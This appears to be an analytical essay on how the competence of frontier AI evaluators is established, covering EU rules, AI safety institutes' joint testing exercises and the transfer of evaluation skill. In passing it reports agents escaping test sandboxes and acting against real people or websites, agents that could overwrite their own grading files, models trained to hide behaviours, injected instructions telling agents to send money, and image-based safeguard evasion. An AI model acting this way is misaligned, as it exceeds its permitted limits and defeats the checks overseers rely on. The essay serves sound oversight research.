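Some exception is necessary while evaluators are scarce, but this one lets the developer decide who is qualified, so it can decide that nobody is. This could matter most for harmful manipulation, which is not among OpenAI's examples of areas for independent evaluation (biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming). However, signatories must keep track of their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so the office could ask which evaluators applied and why the developer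 rejected them.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. Signatories must also publish their criteria for assessing applications. This could help a good firm that no developer has heard of, and outsiders will be able to criticise criteria that favour name recognition over relevant skills.

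### Experts appointed by the Commission

The EU can also choose an evaluator itself. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer has complied with the law. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this, who must meet the Act's criteria for its scientific panel: expertise in AI, independence from developers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

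The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how to choose external evaluators. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can publish a call with selection criteria, and may also keep a standing list of experts for later appointments. It can also use public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members, whose experience includes frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and societal impact.

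The regulation is specific about independence and security but leaves the details of competence to each call. It does not require the Commission to match experts to risks, so a specialist in societal impact could be appointed to test a model's hacking ability, though the Commission would be unlikely to do this. The Commission can appoint people from a standing list without another selection procedure, so the list should record the risks and methods in which each expert has proven skill.

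The regulation lists three grounds on which the Commission can end an expert's appointment: serious doubt about the expert's independence after a change in circumstances, inadequate protection of confidential information, and a developer's objection that "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Incompetence is therefore a listed ground only if the developer objects, and a developer has little reason to object when the result is favourable.

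The independence rules could also make it harder to appoint the most experienced people. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the people with the most experience of frontier models work for organisations that have them. Former employees of evaluation firms and academics who have built their own tests may be the best alternatives.

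The experts may also need skills they have had few chances to practise. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. Someone who has only sent prompts to a model through an online service would not know how to use most of this access.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that every audit of a frontier developer should state how much confidence its conclusions deserve. They defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

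| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
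| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Investigates deeply enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer states that its coding agent has never escaped from a test environment. At AAL-1, the auditor might test the agent and read the developer's incident reports. At AAL-2, it might also inspect logs and interview the staff who ran the tests. At AAL-3, the auditor might search for incidents involving all the company's models, including those it uses only internally. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had deleted or altered the logs.

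The levels grade the depth of an audit, not the ability of the auditor. A firm that specialises in data protection could receive all the information needed for an AAL-2 audit, including the full records of a biology test, and fail to notice that the questions were far too easy, while a virologist with much less access might notice at once. Higher levels are harder to reach, so a properly completed AAL-3 audit would be some evidence of the auditor's skill. But another expert would first have to confirm that the audit was done properly.

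Brundage and colleagues therefore treat competence separately. They propose specialty endorsements for auditors, tiered certifications and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The proposed body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or other organisations that might seek accreditation, so they know the work well but also have an interest in how strict the requirements are.

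An audit report could state both the assurance level and the auditor's accredited scope. A reader would then know, for example, that an AAL-2 audit covered biological and cyber risks but the auditor was endorsed only for cyber.

### How well choice by reputation works

The great advantage of choosing evaluators by reputation is speed. A developer that discovers a new risk in March can bring in a specialist in April, whereas a UKAS-accredited laboratory would have to wait months to extend its accreditation to cover that risk. Developers are also unusually good at recognising a bad test, because their own staff know the models and run similar tests.

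A developer that chooses its own evaluator is judging the competence of the organisation that will judge its model. Even a developer that wants an honest result may prefer an evaluator whose methods resemble its own, which will tend to miss the same things the developer does. A less scrupulous developer could choose a firm that is weak at elicitation, and the public would probably not notice.

Evaluators also have few customers. The chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the rules for models with systemic risk. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline, and payment never depends on the result. An evaluator could still lose a large part of its future work by annoying two or three companies.

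Contracts can hide evidence that should determine an evaluator's reputation. OpenAI reviews outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and they can publish only with its approval. METR disclosed in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which it said was not true of any other report on METR's website. When a developer can block publication, outsiders can't know whether an evaluator's published reports are typical of its work. For evaluations after a model's release, the Code of Practice normally limits any delay in publication to 30 business days.

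A good reputation can also lead people to trust an evaluator for skills it hasn't demonstrated. Irregular, a security firm, was an established tester of OpenAI's models, but its record of testing models' hacking ability had not shown whether it could keep them contained. In July 2026, it told OpenAI that a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated hacking test to the internet, and that a model had broken into a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target.

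Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent analysis of auditors' work and publish the results. Comparing an evaluator's conclusions about a model with what users did with it after release would be a useful check. If an evaluator reported that a model couldn't complete a certain kind of attack, and criminals used the model for that attack a month later, developers considering hiring the evaluator should be able to find out.

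## What AI safety institutes can evaluate, and how their skills are shown

Governments also test frontier models through AI safety institutes and similar offices. These institutes can run some tests that private evaluators can't, especially tests whose correct answers are state secrets. But like METR and Apollo Research, they rely mainly on reputation. The best public evidence of their skills is their own reports and three exercises in which they tested the same models.

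### What each institute has worked on

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department and has published studies of cyberattacks and persuasion. It found, for example, that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This kind of comparison takes skill in elicitation, because a poor set-up for the open models would have made the gap look wider.

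Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were public and attracting good technical staff despite paying less than industry. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and they warn that its early access to them has been under threat. If developers stopped sharing unreleased models, the institute's staff would lose practice in testing them as well as information about them.

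The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This count is evidence of experience, but it doesn't measure how often CAISI's results were right. In May 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release, including in classified computing environments and sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

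Unlike its British counterpart, the EU AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model. It also has experience testing agents. It was one of three institutes that ran the hacking tests in the third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The other institutes showed narrower skills in the joint exercises:

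| Institute | Its work in the exercises |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the tests of chatbots in ten languages and of agents in nine |
| Japan | Provided translations of a Japanese safety dataset and ran its own tests in Japanese |
| Canada | Translated prompts and judged answers in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu |
| France | Tried the agent tests on a different model, with new instructions for the AI judge |
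| Korea | Measured how a model's size and the randomness of its output affect an agent's safety |

Much of this work depended on native speakers, but the five axes for bounding competence don't include language. Knowledge of local law matters too. One prompt was meant to get a model to violate the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada. A reviewer who didn't know this would have marked a harmless answer as a failure.

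### Knowledge that only governments hold

Some tests require classified information. Suppose a model suggests a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the only reliable evidence on whether it would work is secret. A biologist outside government might dismiss a correct answer or raise the alarm about a wrong one. A government specialist with access to the evidence could grade the model's answer properly.

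*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues linked to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares four arrangements for designing such tests. An institute can design the test alone, work with contractors, or fund an outside organisation to design it independently. In the fourth arrangement, the AI company designs it. Contractors bring specialist skills and can sometimes work with classified material, but coordinating with them takes time. Outside organisations are freer to experiment, but the institute has less control over quality.

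The choice depends on these criteria:

| About the risk | About the method |
|---|---|
| How rare is the necessary expertise? | How much access to the model does the work require? |
| Does the work require secret information? | How much will the test cost to develop? |
| How soon is the test needed? | What technical skills does it require? |
| Do the designers have a strong incentive to prevent the harm? | How easily can others verify that the test works? |

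The paper's abstract mentions nine criteria, but the text numbers only these eight. Officials would first use the criteria to identify who can design a test, then choose among those candidates by speed and independence.

The most suitable evaluator can differ within one category of risk. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that institutes design any test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, since this could require secret data and extensive access to the model. For an uplift study of whether a model helps people use public information, they propose funding several outside organisations. A scope of competence that said only "biological risks" would not distinguish between these two kinds of evaluation.

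They also warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances. Much of the work on biological risk requires none, because a test can ask about harmless skills such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure. The paper is about designing tests, not running them, although they note that the two are hard to separate. An evaluator who doesn't know how a test was made may misread the result.

A government that holds secrets may still be unable to use them in a test. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the US government lacks workable ways to give model evaluators clearances and classified data. CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce address part of this, but an agreement to test in a classified environment doesn't show that the right weapons expert will be there.

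Institutes can also keep unclassified tests private. If a test's questions become public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, which would make those models' scores poor evidence of what they can do. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding part of each dataset and says the institutes are well suited to keeping it.

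### The first joint exercise: three scores for one model

The institutes work together in the network that later published the guide for outside evaluators. The network's joint exercises are the closest thing this field has to proficiency tests.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results on two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer.

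| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

(An F1 score combines how much of the right answer the model gives with how little it adds that is wrong.)

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples. To find out why their scores still differed, the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted its final answer. If the limit is too low, the model may be cut off before it states an answer, and the software marks the question wrong.

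The SQuAD gap came from deliberate choices about prompting. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team spent longer on the prompt and asked the model to reason first, and the model scored 9.4 points higher than in the British test. The American score is the better estimate of what the model could do with help, while the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get.

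The stated uncertainties are the most worrying part of these results. The British SQuAD score had a stated uncertainty of about half a point, yet a different prompt moved it by almost ten points. The "±" evidently did not include the effect of the evaluator's own choices, such as the prompt.

The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did best in English. Nobody else ran that test, so it provides little evidence of whether the institutes would have agreed.

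### The second exercise: ten languages and an AI judge

The network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. The institutes had more than 6,000 prompts translated, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A third model judged the answers, and reviewers from the institutes then checked its judgements.

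Reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The AI judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. It often misjudged answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

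The Japanese results show why a rate of disagreement can mislead. Reviewers read 400 answers from each model on one of the datasets. They found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model, of which the judge caught 41, and 30 from the second, of which it caught 11. The judge therefore missed 49% of the first model's unacceptable answers and 63% of the second's. It still looked more reliable on the second model, because it disagreed with the reviewers on whether an answer was acceptable in only 5% of cases, compared with 10% for the first.

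The human judgements had problems too. A French and an English reviewer read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to help a wrongdoer. One person did all the Telugu reviews. Reviewers could also see which model wrote each answer and the AI judge's verdict, which may have influenced them.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin tests, using the same settings with only slight differences in the computing environment. Repeating tests this way can show whether a result is repeatable, but it gives an institute little chance to show that it can choose good settings itself.

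### The third exercise: agents

By July 2025 the institutes had moved on to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two sets of tests.

Singapore led the first set, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but involved a file with a hidden instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. One AI judge disagreed with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and a second judge in 23–41%. The second exercise used different models and tasks, but the higher disagreement rates in this one suggest that agents' behaviour is harder to grade than chatbots' answers.

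Evaluation is difficult partly because evaluators must distinguish safety from incompetence. The agents left harmful tasks unfinished more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team investigated and found that the agents were struggling to use the Farsi tools, not holding back. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A less careful evaluator might have reported the unfinished tasks as a sign of good safeguards.

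The second set of tests covered hacking. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 practice tasks from two benchmarks. They agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at each task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, then each varied different settings. Most of the changes made little difference. Removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the budget produced almost no extra successes.

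This seems to contradict the first exercise, in which small differences mattered a lot. One explanation is that the models were too weak to benefit from more help. In other hacking tests, the British institute found that bigger budgets raised success rates. An institute that kept the 2.5-million limit because of this exercise could therefore badly underestimate newer models. Seah and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to more capable models.

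The test environment also had faults. In one task, the instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another, both agents failed every attempt, and an agent could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. A search of the records for one benchmark found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The agents might have failed some of these tasks anyway, but an evaluator who looked only at the scores would have blamed the models for every failure.

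### How far the exercises resemble proficiency tests

In all three exercises, several institutes worked on the same models and published enough detail for outsiders to learn from their mistakes. But their aim was to improve methods, not to grade one another. No institute could fail, because nobody set an assigned value or a pass mark beforehand.

The institutes also helped one another throughout the exercises. In the first, their experts met every week, and Singapore could correct its score after seeing the others' work. This was a good way to learn, but a proficiency test would have recorded the original 89.9%. In the later exercises, the institutes mostly divided up the work. If Singapore runs a test and Kenya grades the Swahili answers, the result depends on both and shows little about either alone.

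The exercises were also limited to general knowledge, safeguards, fraud, leaks and hacking. They did not cover biological weapons, scheming or human uplift studies, where mistakes could be more serious and the right answer is harder to establish.

The network could get much closer to a proficiency test by repeating the first exercise under stricter rules. Each institute would receive the same model, which researchers had trained to hide a skill, and would submit its result before talking to the others. The network could then publish the original scores alongside the corrected ones. An institute might find this embarrassing, but Singapore has already let the network publish both of its scores, which makes Singapore's later work easier to trust.

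### A guide with a declared boundary

The network's July 2026 guide for outside evaluators is a good example of experts stating the limits of their advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science confined it to automated evaluations of language models that use existing tests. It chose these partly for the sake of beginners, and partly because they give consistent results at scale. It left out the following:

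| Excluded work | Reason in the guide |
|---|---|
| Agentic evaluations | They raise further problems, which other publications cover in more depth |
| Expert assessment of a model's professional skills | It requires specialists in the field |
| Human uplift studies | RAND, a research organisation, has published separate advice |
| Red-teaming | No specific reason, and the exclusion applies even to the parts that software can do |
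| Propensity tests | No specific reason |
| Designing new tests and interpreting results | No specific reason |

The network says it may cover some of these areas later. Agents were the priority for further guidance after the network's July meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The boundary marks what the institutes were ready to recommend to others. Their own skills extended beyond it, since they had already tested agents together. An accreditor could use the guide to write one line of an evaluator's scope, but because of the last row of the table, that line would cover getting a valid score and not interpreting it.

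The guide is fairly precise within its scope. To avoid tuning a set-up to the test, an evaluator should divide the questions into three separate groups. It explores with two to five questions, adjusts its prompts and settings on about 70–80% of them, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. On small benchmarks, this makes the final score less precise. With 200 questions, an evaluator might keep 50 for the end. If the model got 80% of those right, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, which is more than the gap between the British and American scores on SQuAD. The guide describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more.

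NIST is extending its own testing in stages. ExecutiveGov reports that its AITE programme will first accept only a few additional tests and models while it refines its procedures for working with outside partners. The next phase will add more kinds of task, modality and domain. Private evaluators could sensibly extend their scopes in the same way.

### Whether governments should do the testing themselves

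In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would examine developers periodically. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, questions whether the private assessors are necessary.

She argues that the US government uses accredited private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to check. But there are only about five frontier developers, and hardly any private firms are qualified to assess them. In her view, government testers might be ready sooner. They would also have easier access to the classified data, and the developers would not be paying them.

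Even a small number of developers could create a lot of testing work, however. If five developers each released six models a year, and each model needed 20 working days of testing in each of four risk areas, there would be 120 tests a year. A specialist team with 220 working days a year could complete 11 of them, so CAISI would need about 11 teams, or more if several developers released models in the same month. Khan accepts that the volume could grow and considers a mixture of public and private testing reasonable.

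Khan's main concern is CAISI's capacity. A draft bill in Congress implied funding of about $100 million a year. She thinks this would cover the computing for tests, but that CAISI would struggle to build classified computing facilities and to hire experts whom AI companies pay far more. CAISI would also have to simultaneously write standards, certify assessors and work out how to measure whether AI is speeding up its own development.

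OpenAI's proposal makes this more serious because it would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI did not finish its evaluation by the deadline. The requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI had the most work. CAISI could not block a release in any case, but if it missed the deadline, nobody would have its findings. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which seems clearly better, though a developer would reasonably want to know how many extensions CAISI could have.

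OpenAI wanted several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that governments should not rely on a single institute either, because its public budget could shrink and leave the country with nothing to fall back on. They add that private organisations can try new methods more quickly, and that several of them can repeat the same test. In the long run, they would like governments mainly to oversee a market of independent evaluators.

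Even if CAISI certified private assessors, it would still need to hire experts, because telling a good test of a hacking agent from a bad one takes much the same skills as running the test. CAISI should probably run the tests that require secrets, plus enough of the others to stay in practice, and certify private firms for the rest. Its staff would gradually lose the ability to judge tests if they stopped running them altogether.

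### Who checks the institutes

An institute's competence affects more than its own reports, because governments may ask it to approve other evaluators. Yet outside checks on institutes appear weak. Developers see the results and can dispute them, but have little reason to complain when an institute misses a danger. Institutes also take part in joint exercises with each other, but these have no failing result.

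The British institute has had one serious failure. In August 2026, it reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had given them. It had connected the agents to the internet to imitate a real attacker's tools. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its evaluations. It had resumed most of its work by the start of October.

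The institute handled the failure openly, and the National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, supported the improvements. But the institute itself set the conditions for resuming and announced that it had met them. If an accredited laboratory had a similar failure, its accreditor could suspend the affected part of its scope and send assessors before restoring it.

Publication allows outsiders to do some checking. For example, the detailed results of the third exercise show that making the models' output more random reduced the success of one hacking agent, Model E, and hardly affected the other, Model F. The summary of findings swaps the two models. Any careful reader can find this mistake, but hardly anyone could find a similar one in a classified report. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the tests for which governments have the best claim to special competence.

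Accreditation bodies deal with a similar problem by evaluating one another, and the institutes could too. A British specialist with the right clearance could watch CAISI run a biological test, and an American could do the same in London. The visiting specialists could publish the scope they examined and whether the host passed, without revealing the test questions. Institutes whose governments do not share secrets could begin with unclassified work, such as hacking tests on open-weight models.

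## Whether evaluation skill carries over between modalities, architectures and domains

Accreditors, regulators and developers have to guess how well an evaluator's skill carries over to systems it has not tested. CREST assumes that experience of penetration testing helps with AI, while the EU's designation codes treat text and images as separate competences. No published study appears to have tested these assumptions directly, by giving the same human evaluators several kinds of model and counting the faults they found.

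There is indirect evidence, but much of it isn't about people's skill. Suppose the firm that tests healthcare chatbots takes on a product that also reads photographs of rashes. Any of these might carry over:

- The result: the chatbot's refusal rate in text predicts its refusal rate with photographs.
- The method: the firm's questions and automatic grader still give valid scores.
- The skill: the firm's staff notice what no longer works and build a test that does.

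If the old results and methods fail, the firm has more work to do, but its staff might do that work well. Studies of results and methods therefore show how much an evaluator would have to do afresh, and say less about whether it could. The available evidence, from strongest to weakest, is roughly this:

| Evidence | What it measures | Value as evidence about evaluators' skill |
|---|---|---|
| One automated evaluator, tested on models with planted behaviours | A method | Fairly good, but only for an AI evaluator and text models |
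| Faults in published tests of agents | Mistakes by skilled people in a newer kind of testing | Moderate, since nobody measured the same people on older kinds |
| Different set-ups scoring the same model | The effect of an evaluator's choices | Moderate |
| Automatic graders compared with experts | A method | Limited |
| Safety scores in text and in images | A result | Weak |
| Advice on who should test what | Nothing | Very weak |

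### The nearest thing to a direct test

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the evaluator. They trained 56 versions of one language model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Two of the four learned the behaviour from documents that described it and two from example conversations that showed it. In each pair, one version was trained more effectively not to confess.

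The evaluator investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. But the success rate with this tool was 83–87% on the versions that had learned from documents, which implies about 31% on those that had learned from conversations.

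This result should worry anyone who writes scopes, because all 56 versions had the same architecture, modality and size, so none of the usual ways of bounding competence would have separated the easy ones from the hard ones. An evaluator could truthfully advertise a success rate of 85% and then find less than a third of the hidden behaviours in other models that matched on all three properties.

The tools also suited different behaviours. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60.

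The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a human team might have adapted better. The experiment is good evidence that a method can fail to carry over, but weaker evidence that a skilled person would miss the failure.

### From answering questions to acting as an agent

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular tests of agents. They asked whether an agent could pass a task only by having the ability in question (task validity), and whether the scoring correctly recognised success (outcome validity). Seven of the ten had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The distortions were often large:

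| Test | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, customer service for an airline | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the files that check their work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The checks vary too few properties of the input | About 31 points too high |
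| OSWorld, tasks in a web browser | Websites changed after the test came out | 28 points too low for one agent |
| WebArena, use of websites | Lenient matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |

In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent leaves the booking unchanged, but so does an agent that has crashed, and an agent that did nothing scored higher than one built on GPT-4o.

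Capable researchers built these tests, and leading AI companies used many of them. The researchers' mistakes were mostly in the agent's environment or in the check on what the agent had done. A multiple-choice exam has no environment and a very simple check, so running such exams would give an evaluator little practice at avoiding these mistakes.

However, the habits that expose these faults are quite general. Zhu and colleagues recommend confirming that a correct solution passes, and investigating when agents fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones. The idle agent is like a chemist's blank sample, which a laboratory runs to confirm that its instrument reads zero when there is nothing to measure. Someone from another field who routinely runs such checks might find the fault in τ-bench sooner than an agent specialist who doesn't.

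The study also can't show that agent tests are worse than older ones, because Zhu and colleagues did not apply the same checks to question-answering tests. A later audit of 445 capability benchmarks found weaknesses in nearly all of them. Agent tests seem to have different faults from older tests, though not necessarily more.

An evaluator of agents must also measure what a single score leaves out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks with 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some tools fail. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little.

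One of their measures, consistency, shows how much an evaluator can miss by running a task only once. For a task that the agent completes in a proportion p of its attempts, consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores only 0.36, but an evaluator used to running each question once would probably record the task as a success.

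Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident than they were because the answer key sometimes marked correct answers wrong. An evaluator who trusted the key would have attributed its errors to the agents. But the study used one scaffold per benchmark, and other scaffolds could give different reliability figures.

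### The same model and test, but different scores

Whose skill carries over matters mainly when two competent evaluators would get different scores. Scores differ between set-ups by anywhere from very little to almost the whole scale.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and settings. This could be chance, since the test has only 198 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in software, changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

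The computer an evaluation runs on can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and varied only the memory and processing power. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Some agents begin a statistics task by installing large software packages, which under tight limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

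The biggest gaps in scores come from plain errors. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One recorded a model's output only up to the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so the benchmark recorded an empty answer, and fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 points. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with consistent settings, nine of ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

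Catching the errors and making the choices require different skills. Anyone who read a few of Qwen3.6's recorded answers would have seen that they were empty, and the habit of reading recorded answers should carry over to almost any kind of system. Choosing a memory limit for a coding agent is harder because the right limit depends on what the evaluator decides to measure, and someone who has tested only chatbots might not know that the limit is a choice.

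More tasks won't necessarily make up for a poor choice of scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how reliably a test ranks the underlying models:

R = σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MT</sub>/n<sub>T</sub> + σ²<sub>MS</sub>/n<sub>S</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>/(n<sub>T</sub>n<sub>S</sub>))

Here σ²<sub>M</sub> is the variance due to lasting differences between models. σ²<sub>MT</sub> is the variance due to some models being better suited to particular tasks, σ²<sub>MS</sub> is the equivalent for scaffolds, and σ²<sub>e</sub> is the remaining variance. The evaluator uses n<sub>T</sub> tasks and n<sub>S</sub> scaffolds. R is 1 for a perfectly reliable ranking.

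Suppose the first three variances are 1 and the last is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, R is 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, while six scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.83. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have improved R by at most 0.10. An evaluator that knows only one scaffold therefore can't compensate just by running more tasks with it.

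Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models would agree under two different scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.15 on a test of web browsing to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results, though the estimates were quite uncertain. How much an evaluator's choice of scaffold matters may thus depend heavily on the kind of agent test.

Some studies found that scaffolds had small effects. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, the average effect of each scaffold was less than one point, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. Changing the scaffold moved any single model's score by at most 5.3 points. Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks in *Safety Under Scaffolding* and found that scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variation in results.

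Averages can hide opposite effects on different models. One of Gringras's scaffolds split each question into parts for several copies of the model. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 look 16.8 points less safe and Llama 4 look 18.8 points safer. Changing otherwise identical items from multiple choice to open answers also shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks he compared. He scored the two formats differently, so the shift reflects the whole method of measurement rather than a change in the model.

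### From text to images and other languages

A model that refuses a dangerous request in text may comply when part of the request is in a picture. *MMAligner* (2026) compared text requests with versions that had the same meaning but included images. With images, the refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by an average of 31.6 percentage points across four open models, and by 22 and 26 points in two closed models. Part of the drop might be because the harmful intent was less obvious in the versions with images.

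An evaluator can't reliably estimate a model's safety score with images by subtracting a fixed number of points from its text-only score, because the gap varies a lot between models. In *CSR-Bench* (2026), adding images lowered the safety scores of six models by 7.0 to 13.8 points and raised a seventh model's score by 4.7.

The order of the models can change as well. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three models a written safety reminder and measured how often harmful requests still succeeded:

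| Model | Harmful request in text | Harmful request in an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |

LLaVA-CoT looked the safest of the three models in text but was the least safe with images. Three models and 100 samples are too few to show how common such reversals are, but even one reversal rules out a simple correction of text results to predict image results.

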